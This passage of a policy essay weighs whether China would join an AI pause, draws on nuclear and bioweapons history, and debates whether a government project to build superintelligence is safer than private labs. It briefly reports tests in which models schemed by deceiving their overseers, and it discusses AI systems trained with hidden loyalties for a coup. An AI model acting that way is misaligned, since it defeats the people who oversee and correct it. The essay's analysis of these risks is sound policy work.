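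Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national advisory committee on AI strategy, said that "development is paramount" and opposed restrictions imposed "simply because of one concern or another". But he made an exception for systems that could exceed their original design limits or rewrite their own goals. That exception covers much of what people worried about misalignment fear, but it is narrower than a pause and would work only if developers could recognize such a system before building it. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who moderated the session, warned that companies might not know in advance when a model would cross the limits they had set for it.

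Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI development strategy, said that evidence and market forces should determine the pace, rather than powerful people with vested interests. He cited civil aviation as a model, since strict safety rules coexist with innovation there, and wanted companies to be required to report incidents. The panelists also saw room for cooperation on safety through the AI dialogue that Washington and Beijing had announced in September.

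So the advisers refused a general slowdown but accepted binding rules on particular dangers. Opponents of a pause in Washington, such as Johnson, mostly accept less regulation than that. But the advisers do not make policy, and Gao's laboratory has an interest in avoiding a pause.

Xu Zhijun, a rotating chairman of Huawei, had given a different reason in October. According to ifeng's *美国巨头们呼吁放缓AI开发* (2026), Xu said that people in China probably feel the dangers of AI much less than Americans do because Chinese models are weaker. He said Chinese developers should catch up first, and that once their models are good enough, they will sense the same risks and reach the same judgment as American companies.

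Xu's view resembles the Subversion world in Roussel and colleagues' model, where the country ahead wants to stop and the country behind doesn't. But it implies that Chinese reluctance could fade as the gap closes, which is a problem for Aschenbrenner's plan to negotiate from a long lead. Euronews' *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* (2026) draws the opposite inference, that a country is unlikely to agree to slow down when it has nearly caught up. Since being behind and being nearly level can apparently both serve as reasons to continue, the size of the gap alone is weak evidence of whether China would sign an agreement.

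Some Chinese experts were more open to a pause in 2023. Several from the mainland and Hong Kong supported the open letter calling for a halt to training systems stronger than GPT-4, according to South China Morning Post's *Several Chinese AI experts back call by Musk and others*. Later that year Andrew Yao, one of the country's most prominent computer scientists, signed a statement warning that advanced AI could endanger humanity's existence.

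### Two suspicions that mirror each other

Some Chinese commentators think that both sides of the American dispute over slowing down AI share the goal of containing China. Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, interviewed several of them for Global Times, a Communist Party newspaper. Ma Jihua, a telecom analyst, said that officials who reject a moratorium want to uphold American technological hegemony, and that executives who ask for a slowdown want to stop Chinese competitors from catching up. Li Yong, a trade researcher, called the talk of runaway AI a "face-saving excuse" for companies whose enormous investments had not produced an overwhelming lead.

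This has the same structure as the American argument that China would not really stop, and that any promise to do so would be a way of gaining ground. "No company will actually slow down," Ma said of the Americans. "They all want others to slow down while they keep running." Each side trusts its own government's intentions, doubts the other's and sees the other's worries about safety as a tactic, and can do so without deciding whether AI systems can be kept under control.

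Zhou Mi, another of Qi's interviewees, said that Americans assume other countries "will do to them what they would do to others". The same could be said of his colleagues, who assumed that an American call for restraint must be an attempt to gain an advantage.

The Chinese suspicion has some basis. Amodei asked for tighter chip controls in the same essay, and Global Times' *GT Economic Investigates* (2026) observes that the companies asking for a slowdown were still adding computing power and preparing new models and public share offerings. But the companies' own accounts since then count against Ma's prediction. Faisal reports that Anthropic said it had postponed its main training run, partly to fix more than 18,000 internal security issues, and Altman said that OpenAI had also slowed its internal work "at a real competitive cost".

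Global Times chooses which experts to quote, so the interviews are better evidence of what the party wants people to hear than of what China's leaders believe. American politicians also speak to an audience, so their statements call for the same caution. Still, if Chinese leaders do believe what the experts say, they would see an American offer of a mutual pause as a trick, especially if it came with new export restrictions.

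### Is China racing to superintelligence?

Rejecting a slowdown doesn't show that a country is racing. Several researchers think that China isn't, or at least wasn't until recently. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, traced the origins of the race idea and concludes that the story of China racing to superintelligence for lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall and colleagues quote this passage and add that some of these people probably believe the story, while others may be exaggerating the threat on purpose.

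Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how technology companies used the story of an AI race to press for export controls, military partnerships and lighter regulation. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, says in the article that attaching the word China to anything in Washington will "get it done". In The Obsolete Newsletter in November 2024, the journalist Garrison Lovely called the evidence behind a congressional commission's proposal for an AI Manhattan Project "threadbare".

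This is good evidence about why the story spread, but people with something to sell can still be right about a threat. Judging whether the story is true requires looking at what China is doing.

ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question*, from early 2025, reviews the evidence through a staged debate between a "Believer" who thinks China is racing to artificial general intelligence (AGI) and a "Skeptic" who doesn't. Much of the debate is about official language. In 2023 the Politburo, the party's top decision-making group, called for the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng*, which can mean AGI or merely "general-purpose AI". The Believer takes this as a sign of ambition. The Skeptic answers that an article in People's Daily, the party's main newspaper, soon explained the phrase as AI that can do many tasks and called the field immature. When the industry ministry funded "AGI" projects, it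 grouped them with the metaverse and humanoid robots and asked for data centers with only 1,024 advanced chips, at a time when American companies were building clusters of 100,000.

Later policy fits the Skeptic's reading. The newsletter High Capacity notes that China's "AI+" plan, which promotes AI throughout the economy, does not directly mention AGI. When Xi led a Politburo study session on AI in 2025, he called it a strategic technology but did not mention AGI. The term itself can also mislead foreign readers. In *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki*, Qian describes an "AGI Bar" in Shanghai whose owners joke that the place is all about bubbles. Qian recommends asking what a speaker means by AGI and which people in China are supposed to want it.

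Chinese founders do want to build AGI. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek said, "Our destination is AGI," and Yang Zhilin of Moonshot AI called it the only meaningful thing to do in the next ten years. But Chinese spending on AI was much smaller than American spending. ChinaTalk compared Alibaba's plan to spend about $17.5 billion a year on computing infrastructure with the $77.8 billion Amazon spent in 2024. The Bank of China promised about $28 billion a year for AI, but spread it over chips, robots, new materials and drones, while the American Stargate project aimed to spend $100 billion a year on computing power.

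The Believer objects that Chinese companies would build large clusters if American export controls let them buy the chips. The Skeptic replies that China added more than a million AI chips in 2024, enough for several very large clusters, but spread them across many small ones. The Skeptic argues that if investors or officials had expected AGI soon, someone would have concentrated the chips. ChinaTalk judged that the Skeptic had the stronger case, especially on government policy, but said its verdict would change if the state or major investors radically concentrated resources and changed their public tone.

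Other evidence suggests that China's ambitions for AI are ordinary economic ones. Paul Triolo, a technology analyst, writes in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* that the companies building China's most advanced models are civilian and have few or no links to the military. The US government disagrees about at least one of them, the model developer Zhipu, which it put on a trade blacklist in January 2025 for helping to modernize China's armed forces. The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence* (2025) argues that Beijing pursues long-term development goals while Silicon Valley pursues superintelligence. Chinese companies also give away the weights of many of their best models, the files that let anyone run them. A country that expected its next model to give it power over everyone else would be unlikely to allow this.

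Some evidence points the other way. Hannas, Chang and Chou found in *Wuhan's AI Development* (2025), a study for Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, that China's top state-funded AI institutes were exploring a different route to AGI, in which algorithms learn by being embodied in the real world. Someone who counts only giant language models and the chips to train them could miss such a program. Gao Wen himself wrote in People's Daily in February 2025 that AI was moving from its weak to its strong form, and called it a commanding height in the competition between great powers.

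Much of the case that China is not racing is now more than a year old, a long time in this field, and the state's attention to AI has since grown. Xi gave the keynote address at China's World AI Conference in July 2026, where, according to DigiChina's *Forum*, Beijing was pitching its own model for global AI development. Chinese laboratories also talk about recursive self-improvement, though ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* says they are far from achieving it. None of this amounts to the radical concentration of resources that ChinaTalk said to watch for. Rendall and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that China did not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, but they cite ChinaTalk's review, so the two judgments are not independent.

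The Chinese state has also held its companies back for its own reasons. In 2023, Baidu had to wait months for permission to release its Ernie chatbot to the public because regulators wanted to control what such systems would say. That slowed deployment rather than training, so it is only a partial precedent for a pause. But the Communist Party is so protective of its power that it has a selfish reason to fear an AI that nobody can control. People who most distrust the Chinese government should perhaps expect it to stop such a system quickly, provided officials hear about the danger and dare to report it.

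### How far behind is China?

The gap between the two countries looks small in model performance and large in computing power. Euronews reports that, according to Stanford University's AI Index, the best American model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, led the best Chinese one by 39 points, or 2.7 percent, as of March 2026. JPMorgan analysts quoted by Qi said that Chinese models released over the summer, including Moonshot's Kimi K3, had come close to the best American models while being free to download and much cheaper to run.

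A lead of 2.7 percent on a test score can't be converted directly into months, and it covers only released models. American laboratories have stronger models that they haven't released, so the real gap is probably larger.

The difference in hardware is clearer, though the comparisons are older. In ChinaTalk's debate from early 2025, the Skeptic points out that nobody in China was building clusters on the American scale. That May, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said DeepSeek might become a closer competitor if it had as much computing power as it wanted, according to The Cairo Review. Anthropic favors chip controls, so Clark had a reason to stress the shortage.

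Chinese companies have adapted to this shortage of computing power, which American export controls helped to cause. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) describes scarce compute as a "managed condition rather than a crisis" for the laboratories, though their engineers lose time adapting models to Chinese chips. It also reports that these laboratories generally treat safety as compliance with rules rather than a research priority of their own. This weakens the hope that a Chinese system would be less likely to escape control than an American one.

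If China is following closely behind the leader, one would expect its models to be nearly as good despite its much weaker hardware. Copying a method takes far fewer resources than discovering it, and distillation reduces the resources needed even further. Following closely also fits Xu's advice to catch up first and worry afterward.

This matters for an American pause because a follower slows somewhat when it has no leader to follow. If the United States stopped, Chinese companies could probably reach the present frontier, but they would then have to make further advances on their own with much less computing power. In the worked example above, China wins 80 percent of the time if it breaks a pause that the United States keeps. If it won only half the time, the broken pause would be worth 0.8 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.48, up from 0.288, and an American with the beliefs in the table's first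 row would need to be 65 percent sure of Chinese compliance to favor a pause, instead of 84 percent.

Supporters of racing can reply that a long pause would give China time to build more chips, and that China might keep secret any discoveries it made in the meantime. Both points are reasonable, but they count much more against an open-ended halt than against a delay of a few weeks, which a lead of several months could absorb. If machines soon take over AI research, China's lack of hardware may hold it back further, since automated researchers need chips to run. But a small lead in time could also matter more in that case, as the dominance doctrine predicts.

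### Three earlier judgments about a rival

Governments have often had to guess whether a hostile state was building a dangerous weapon. Three cases from the last century come up in this debate or are closely relevant to it, and they don't all support the same side.

**The German bomb.** German chemists discovered nuclear fission in Berlin in December 1938, and the following August Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. The fear was sensible, because Germany had excellent physicists, had stopped selling uranium from the mines it had seized in Czechoslovakia and was led by Hitler. But by mid-1942 the German army had concluded that a bomb would not be ready in time to affect the war, and German physicists carried on with a modest reactor program. The Americans were just then starting the Manhattan Project. They did not learn how little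 Germany had achieved until late 1944, when an intelligence mission called Alsos captured German scientists' papers in Strasbourg.

The Manhattan Project continued. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, resigned when he heard that there was no German bomb, but almost nobody else did. After the United States used its bombs on Japan, Stalin turned a small Soviet program, which had benefited from spies in the American one, into a crash effort. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

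Supporters of racing can say that the Americans were right to begin, since they could not know that Germany had given up and a wrong guess could have been disastrous. That is a strong argument for preparing against a rival whose plans are unclear. The case also shows that a program can continue after the fear that justified it is gone, and that racing against a rival who isn't competing can start a real race. But hurrying the bomb project did not much increase the chance that the bomb itself would escape its makers' control, so haste was a less dangerous mistake in 1942 than it would be with AI if misalignment is likely.

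**The missile gap.** After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in October 1957, American intelligence estimated that the Soviets could have 500 intercontinental missiles within a few years. Nikita Khrushchev encouraged such fears by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. The US Air Force, which wanted more missiles, gave some of the highest estimates, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on the "missile gap" in 1960. In September 1961, after new spy satellites photographed much of the Soviet Union, the official estimate fell to between 10 and 25 launchers. The true number was probably four, and the United States was well ahead.

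This case gives the most support to Ó hÉigeartaigh. People with a stake in the estimate inflated the threat, and Soviet boasts inflated it further. That is a reason to discount Chinese founders' announcements that they are heading for AGI. Correcting the estimate did not end the buildup. The United States went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles, and by about 1970 the Soviet Union had more intercontinental missiles than the United States. Triolo fears that talk of an AI race will bring one about in the same way. Amodei warned in 2017 that a race with China could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes", though Triolo now counts him among the advocates of winning it.

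American fear of a missile gap with the Soviet Union ended because satellite images let analysts count launchers. Large data centers are also hard to hide, but algorithms and intentions are much harder to observe, and satellite images would not have shown that DeepSeek was about to release a reasoning model.

**The Soviet germ weapons.** In 1969 President Nixon ended the American biological weapons program without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. Both countries then signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which banned such weapons but did not provide for inspections. Around the time the treaty was being negotiated and ratified, Soviet leaders expanded their program, much of it inside Biopreparat, an organization that was supposed to make medicines and vaccines and came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk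 and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and some Western scientists found the explanation plausible. The scale of the program became clear only after a senior Biopreparat scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the program's existence in 1992.

The Soviet biological weapons program is the best historical evidence for people who expect China to sign a pause and cheat. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, then secretly violated it for almost twenty years behind a civilian front, Biopreparat. The minority in the West who suspected this were right. The case weakens Triolo's reassurance that China's leading laboratories are civilian, because Biopreparat was also civilian on paper.

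But the 1972 treaty had no inspections, so the case is strong evidence against trusting a signature and much weaker evidence against an agreement that outsiders can check. The cheating also did not defeat the United States, because it still had nuclear weapons. Nixon could safely stop alone because germ weapons added little to American security. Anyone who thinks superintelligence would bring a decisive strategic advantage cannot assume that stopping alone or being cheated would be as safe, and needs far better verification than the treaty had.

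The Soviet scientists made a similar argument. Ken Alibek, once Biopreparat's deputy director, wrote that he and his colleagues had believed the Americans were still making germ weapons in secret. He changed his mind only in December 1991, when he toured the American sites and found no sign of them.

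## Why would a government be trusted to build the most powerful AI?

Even if fear of China is justified, it doesn't settle who in the United States should build the most powerful AI. Private companies do it now, but some people who want America to win think the government should take charge, which means trusting it with more power than any state has ever held. Aschenbrenner gives the fullest argument for this in *The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*.

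### Aschenbrenner's case

Aschenbrenner mainly predicts a government AI project, but he also argues that the country needs one. He thinks that once officials see what AI can do, they won't leave it to companies, and that some form of government project will be under way by 2027 or 2028 whether or not it is a good idea. Companies might work for the Pentagon as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, or form a joint venture with it. He expects the leading labs to merge more or less voluntarily, without soldiers occupying them.

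Aschenbrenner's most urgent reason is theft. A spy who copies a model's weights has the model itself, and he doubts that any private company could withstand a determined effort by China's intelligence service. Keeping the weights safe would mean vetting researchers, monitoring them constantly, limiting their freedom to leave, moving them into rooms built for classified work and guarding the data centers. He thinks the risk of theft is almost enough by itself to justify a government project, because thieves would end America's lead and could run the model under their own safety standards instead of its builder's.

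He also worries about private control of superintelligence. He expects it to be the most powerful weapon in existence, at least at first, and democracies don't let private citizens command such weapons. A chief executive whose staff were mostly AI systems might even be able to overthrow the government, because no human employee would need to agree.

The government must be restrained too, and Aschenbrenner argues from history that it can be. He calls his argument Burkean, after Edmund Burke, the eighteenth-century politician who trusted institutions that had lasted. The American military could already kill almost every civilian in the country, but laws, courts, norms and generals who refuse illegal orders have prevented that for more than 200 years. AI companies' own safeguards have a worse record. The blogger Philipp Dubach (2026) reports in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* that after OpenAI's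 board fired Altman in November 2023, about 700 employees threatened to resign, and he was back within five days.

Aschenbrenner thinks a single government project could be more careful than competing companies, which can't easily pause to work on misalignment while their rivals continue. He considers ordinary regulation too slow. He imagines officials deciding whether to delay a training run by three months when safety tests are ambiguous and spies report that China has stolen the weights and is racing ahead.

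He isn't confident that the government would do this well, but he thinks the alternatives are worse. He recalls that the physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for the first $6,000 of government funding for his nuclear research, and that an American committee then ignored a British report on the bomb for months.

### Is a president safer than a chief executive?

In a 2024 interview, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Aschenbrenner whether he would still want a national project if China were not close behind. Aschenbrenner said that Russia, Iran and North Korea would still try to steal the technology. But he conceded that if AI this powerful had arrived in 2005, when America had no serious rival, there would have been more room for the government to stay out. His case for a government project therefore rests partly on fear of other states, and that part is weaker if China isn't racing, though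 his argument about private command of a weapon doesn't depend on China.

Patel also objected that Americans want to beat China because they don't want a top-down authoritarian system to win. If winning means that a top-down government controls the most important technology, he asked, "what's the point?" He preferred to let private companies sell AI widely under strict security rules. Aschenbrenner answered that only two or three companies could afford the computers, which would cost $100 billion or more. If one of them had a six-month lead, he said, the country would be betting that the company's chief executive would be a "benevolent dictator".

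Patel replied that private owners already control dangerous things such as fertilizer factories and water supplies, and that nobody relies on their benevolence. Aschenbrenner said that a fertilizer manufacturer can't overthrow the US government. Patel answered that if a chief executive could use AI for a coup, so could a president, and he named Donald Trump, who he thought would probably be president in 2025. He admitted that a company with a one-year lead would worry him, but said that a president with the same lead would too.

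Aschenbrenner listed the checks he wanted. Congress would have to approve trillions of dollars, and the Senate would ideally confirm whoever ran the project. The courts and the First Amendment would still apply. Allies such as Britain would have a say, as under the Quebec Agreement of 1943, in which Churchill and Roosevelt pooled their countries' nuclear research and promised not to use the bomb without each other's consent. AI systems would follow the Constitution, as generals do when they refuse unlawful orders.

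Patel doubted that two centuries of success proved much, because American institutions had nearly broken several times and dictatorship has been the norm in human history. He compared the argument to saying that nuclear war must be unlikely because 80 years have passed without one. He added that nationalization is hard to undo, so the country should wait for evidence that AI was improving as fast as Aschenbrenner expected. Aschenbrenner was more afraid that the government would act too late.

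Patel and Aschenbrenner ended closer than they began. Patel could accept private companies building AI if they cleared each large training run with the national security adviser and got government help with security. Aschenbrenner said his project would resemble Operation Warp Speed, the 2020 program in which the government paid private companies to develop vaccines. They still disagreed about who would have final authority and how fast AI would improve. If progress is slow and several companies remain close in capability, they can limit the damage a bad owner does, and Patel has the better argument. If one owner suddenly gains a decisive strategic advantage, a government bound by a constitution that has lasted two centuries seems safer than a company whose board gave way in five days.

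### What has come true so far

Dubach compared the essay's predictions with events up to May 21, 2026, and most of the technical ones had proved accurate. Aschenbrenner wrote that models would improve by spending longer on hard problems, as OpenAI's o1 did within months. He expected models to master a graduate-level science test called GPQA within a generation or two. The best score at the time was about 60 percent, and by May 2026 Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had reached 94.3 percent. He also predicted that electricity would limit the growth of American data centers, and the industry came to agree.

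His political predictions mostly failed. The labs had not merged, Congress had not appropriated trillions, and no coalition of democracies had formed. Washington had loosened its export controls, though he had expected it to tighten them. An executive order of November 2025 invoked the Manhattan Project for AI research at national laboratories, but it left the frontier companies independent, and they are still competitors in December 2026.

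Aschenbrenner's deadline has two years left. He also expected Washington to act late and all at once, as it did when Covid arrived in March 2020, so a year without a government takeover doesn't refute him. But he thought shocking progress in AI would lead officials to take control, and the evidence counts against that step in his reasoning, because the progress has come and officials have so far not taken control.

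He also predicted an uproar when Washington discovered that China had infiltrated the labs. In November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a joint report concluding that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities taken from American models. If the Chinese companies mostly used distillation, as in the cases that Anthropic documented, they didn't need spies, because anyone who can buy access to a model can collect its answers. Guarding the weights would not stop distillation. Keeping the best models off the market would, but it would also keep them from the public.

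### The commission's "Manhattan Project-like program"

A similar proposal reached Congress five months after the essay. The *2024 Report to Congress* from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) made 32 recommendations. The first was a "Manhattan Project-like program" that would be "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence, defined as AI that would match people in every kind of thinking and surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. All 12 commissioners voted for the report.

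The commissioners asked Congress to fund multiyear government contracts with leading AI, cloud and data center companies. They also asked that the defense secretary give AI supplies a "DX rating", the highest priority in defense procurement, which obliges suppliers to fill those orders first. The recommendation doesn't cover who would command the resulting system, or what to do if it couldn't be controlled.

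Commissioner Michael Kuiken told Axios (2025) that the project would run through contracts with AI companies and that the executive branch would settle the details. Another commissioner, Jacob Helberg, suggested in a Reuters story on ThePrint that faster permits for data centers might be a good example of partnership. The commission's program is therefore much looser than the wartime one, which the Army ran. The case for it also rests mostly on fear. Kuiken warned of "perpetual strategic disadvantage" if China built the most powerful AI first, according to The Washington Times (2024), but the recommendation gives no reason to think Washington would use such a system well.

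The commission's later work has focused on other things. In 2025 it called for a large initiative to stay ahead in quantum technology and AI, as Breaking Defense reported in *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025). Its *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* (2025) opens with a single agency to enforce export controls and sanctions. In the USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), staff repeated the 2024 definition of artificial general intelligence but were more concerned about Chinese factories, which produce data that could give China an advantage in industrial AI even if export controls succeed. A crash program to build superintelligence would do little to help the United States compete in industrial AI.

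Kuiken and Randall Schriver, who had discussed the AI project with Axios, were vice chair and chair when the commission issued its *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) in November, with 30 recommendations. Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026) describes several, including independent security tests for Chinese open-weight models in sensitive uses. Companies that sell advanced chips to China would also have to certify that the sales don't use up manufacturing capacity that Americans need. The summary doesn't mention a Manhattan Project, but it doesn't cover every recommendation.

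### The Gladstone report

Jeremie and Edouard Harris run Gladstone AI, a company that has advised the US government on the dangers of advanced AI. For *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), they spent a year studying how a national project could work and how it might fail. They interviewed more than 100 people, including special forces operators, former government hackers, AI researchers and constitutional lawyers.

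Harris and Harris conclude that all the frontier labs are "almost certainly CCP-penetrated", meaning that the Chinese Communist Party has spies in them or access to their systems. Insiders told them that foreign states were regularly stealing model weights. One researcher described a running joke that his company was "the leading Chinese AI lab" because of all the spying. The public cases they cite are less dramatic. A former Google engineer passed trade secrets to Chinese companies, and hackers working for the Chinese state stole a Microsoft key that opened customers' encrypted data. These cases make the conclusion plausible, but outsiders can't check the stronger evidence, which comes from anonymous sources.

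If Harris and Harris are right, racing ahead without better security is pointless. They describe a company that comes close to superintelligence while China copies and sabotages its work, then finishes building superintelligence at home. "Until we've secured the labs, there is no lead for us to lose," they write. This suggests that security should come before speed, but they also want construction of a secure data center to begin within months because they think the race has already started. Part of their evidence is a Chinese investment worth about a quarter of a trillion dollars after adjusting for China's lower prices. They appear to mean the Bank of China's pledge, only part of which was for AI.

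Harris and Harris are less trusting than Aschenbrenner. They warn that a government project would still depend on Chinese data center parts and chips made in Taiwan, so it could be sabotaged from the start. They think the country's traditional checks and balances were not designed for superintelligence. They also acknowledge that nobody may be able to control it, which they say should be "a huge factor" in national strategy. Yet they conclude that a project is better than the alternative, in which China builds superintelligence first or Americans can't control their own system. But a government project could also lose control of its system.

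### Could a few officials seize power?

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought examine the danger that Patel raised. Anyone who seizes power today needs the cooperation of many people, including soldiers and officials, who can refuse. AI systems that could do their jobs would remove this obstacle. A leader could replace soldiers and civil servants with systems loyal only to that leader. Someone could train hidden loyalties into systems that the rest of the government then adopts. Or a small group could keep exclusive access to the AI that is best at strategy, hacking and designing weapons. A single secret project would make exclusive access easier, since nobody outside it would have comparable AI.

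The danger weakens Aschenbrenner's Burkean argument, because the checks he praises have always worked through people. An automated army would have no general who could refuse an illegal order. Aschenbrenner sees this, so he wants AI systems to obey the Constitution. But somebody would have to write their instructions and decide what the Constitution requires, and the training would have to work. If it failed, the country would lose this check on its leaders along with control of the AI. So his confidence in the state partly depends on solving misalignment first.

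A supporter of the project can reply that a private company could take all three routes too, and that a company has no internal checks like Congress and the courts. Davidson and colleagues propose remedies that could apply to either. AI systems would refuse to help with a coup, auditors would look for hidden loyalties, and several independent bodies would have access to the most capable systems. A government could adopt all of these rules, but they would be meant to stop its own leaders.

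The earlier worked example shows how much a project would have to improve safety to make up for this danger. In that example, racing was worth 0.588 to an American who trusted the state completely and put the chance of catastrophe at 30 percent. Suppose centralizing AI creates a 10 percent chance that an American victory leads to a dictatorship as bad as a Chinese victory. The value of winning, u, then falls from 1 to 0.92, and the project is worthwhile only if it cuts the chance of catastrophe to about 24 percent. If the chance of dictatorship is 25 percent, the project must cut the chance of catastrophe by more than half, to about 13.5 percent.

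The result also depends on whether the project makes an American victory more likely. If it raised the chance from 80 to 90 percent, it would be slightly better than the private race at a 10 percent chance of dictatorship, even with no gain in safety. Someone who is sure a national project would win can therefore support one without thinking it would be any safer.

### Secrecy, monopoly and alarm abroad

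A secret project would shut out most of the people who study AI safety. Outsiders have found important problems. Dubach notes that in December 2024 the independent group Apollo Research published tests of models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. In those tests, the models sometimes schemed, meaning they pursued a goal by deceiving the people in charge. Apollo could run the tests because it had access to the models. Harris and Harris also learned much of what they know from employees who talked, and in a classified project those employees could go to prison for it.

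Private companies are secretive too. Harris and Harris quote a former researcher who said that labs were trying to crack down on staff suspected of talking to the government. Aschenbrenner expects that companies could still publish models about two years behind the best. Outside researchers could learn a lot from those models if progress were slow, but in the rapid contest that he expects, they would learn little about the government's secret model.

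Centralizing AI would also remove competitors who might notice a mistake or offer something safer. Aschenbrenner replied to Patel that two or three companies wouldn't keep each other honest, because each would be desperate to stop the others from winning. Later slowdowns at Anthropic and OpenAI, in autumn 2026, suggest that rivals can sometimes hold back. But Anthropic's delay lasted only weeks, and Aschenbrenner thinks solving a serious alignment problem might take six months.

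An American project could also provoke China. Patel asked why China wouldn't invade Taiwan or blow up an American data center if it saw the project succeeding. Aschenbrenner thought that the United States would probably have to threaten nuclear retaliation to protect its data centers. He also wanted the country to prepare a version of Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, for use against the Chinese project. Harris and Harris also want an American project to disrupt its rivals' work from the beginning. Because Chinese officials can read these proposals, publishing them adds to the risk of war that Katzke and Futerman describe.

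In *The Project*, Aschenbrenner tries to reduce that risk with an offer modeled on nuclear diplomacy. The United States would share the civilian benefits of superintelligence and promise not to use it offensively against countries that gave up their own projects. But China would have to rely on that promise after losing any way to enforce it. An official project might not alarm Beijing much more than American companies do, since Chinese commentators already treat those companies as instruments of containment. Still, a program whose stated purpose is to defeat China is more threatening to it than a company that sells AI.

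### Could one project be safer?

Despite these objections, centralizing could make AI development more careful. It would end the race among American companies, and in Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams take smaller risks when there are fewer of them, if the enmity between them stays the same. A government in charge of the only American project could stop it with one order. It could also promise China a pause and keep that promise without having to police several companies. Some people who want a mutual pause might therefore welcome a national project. But the government would have to be willing to stop, and the Manhattan Project continued after the German threat had gone.

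In 2025, several proposals considered how to build safety into such a project. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) examines what the government should do to reduce the dangers if it takes direct control, without assuming that centralizing is a good idea. Harris and Harris are most specific about security. They want a new data center with security designed in from the start, because builders can't add it later and the essential parts take years to make. They would also have the project keep testing its methods of controlling AI, and let the results determine which abilities it develops and when. No person or group could use the system without a check from others. The project would also need an "offramp", a way to eventually pass its benefits to ordinary Americans.

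Testing the control methods would do most to prevent misalignment, provided that somebody stops the work when the tests go badly, and requiring several people to agree would do most to prevent a coup, but both take time. Harris and Harris say that the project must balance safety and oversight against speed. The fear of China that justifies the project also puts these safeguards at risk, because an official who believes that China is weeks behind will be tempted to drop whatever causes delay.

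### Is the Manhattan Project a good model?

Energy Secretary Chris Wright has called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) argues that such comparisons are misdirecting AI policy. She thinks analysts have paid too little attention to three parts of the nuclear analogy: command and control, safety, and the idea of a new Manhattan Project. She wants to give the government time to address the dangers of advanced AI.

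Gibbons finds the comparison between nuclear weapons and AI useful as a warning about letting one person decide. An American president can order a nuclear launch without anyone else's consent, and the head of an AI company can decide alone to release a model that might eventually harm millions. A released model causes harm later, through the people who misuse it, but in both cases one person has enormous responsibility. Gibbons points out that most Americans are uncomfortable with the president's sole authority, that members of Congress have proposed limiting it, and that some other nuclear states require more than one person to decide.

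Aschenbrenner wants to take superintelligence away from private individuals so that it has a "sane chain of command", and Harris and Harris want something like the nuclear system so that no single person can use superintelligence unchecked. The American nuclear chain of command is an awkward model for these proposals because it was designed to ensure that only the president could order a launch, and it doesn't stop the president from ordering one.

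The Manhattan Project was fast. The Army ran it under General Leslie Groves, who could choose sites, hire contractors and take over scarce materials, and it produced a bomb within three years. It did worse on security and democratic oversight, the two things for which Aschenbrenner most wants the state. Soviet spies, including the physicist Klaus Fuchs, sent bomb designs to Moscow from inside its most secret laboratory. Most of Congress knew nothing about the project, and Vice President Harry Truman learned the details only after he became president. Aschenbrenner says that the country shouldn't repeat that secrecy toward Congress.

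Dubach also notes that a country that steals a bomb design still needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which states could control, whereas anyone who steals a model's weights can copy them without limit and needs only the chips to run them. So an AI project would need to keep its secrets better than the Manhattan Project did.

### Public ownership without trust in the state

Some people on the left want the government to take over AI for almost the opposite reason. In November 2026, the national security journalist Spencer Ackerman called in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* for seizing the AI companies and paying their owners nothing. Ackerman would use the Defense Production Act, which lets presidents direct private industry for national defense.

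Ackerman starts from distrust of the AI companies' owners, whom he calls "con men cosplaying as Oppenheimers". He objects to a bill that Anthropic drafted because, as he reads it, regulators could block a model only if it threatened more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. He doesn't decide whether AI is dangerous. He says the public can't tell whether the companies are building an extinction machine or committing fraud, and thinks they might be doing both. Either would be a reason to take the technology away from them.

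Ackerman and Aschenbrenner agree that AI could be a weapon of mass destruction and that private executives shouldn't control it. But Aschenbrenner wants closer ties between the companies and the security agencies, while Ackerman considers their existing ties part of the danger. Ackerman's remedy still gives the weapon to the state, and the president who would have to carry out the seizure would then have the power that Patel was worried about.

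## How has cooperation between AI companies and the US state worked in practice?

Dealings between AI companies and the US government since 2025 offer some evidence on the dispute between Aschenbrenner and Ackerman. The government has bought AI for military operations, privately tested new models and briefly kept two of the most capable ones off the market. It has also tried to cut one supplier off from the whole defense industry for refusing its terms.

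### Contracts, tests, science and shares

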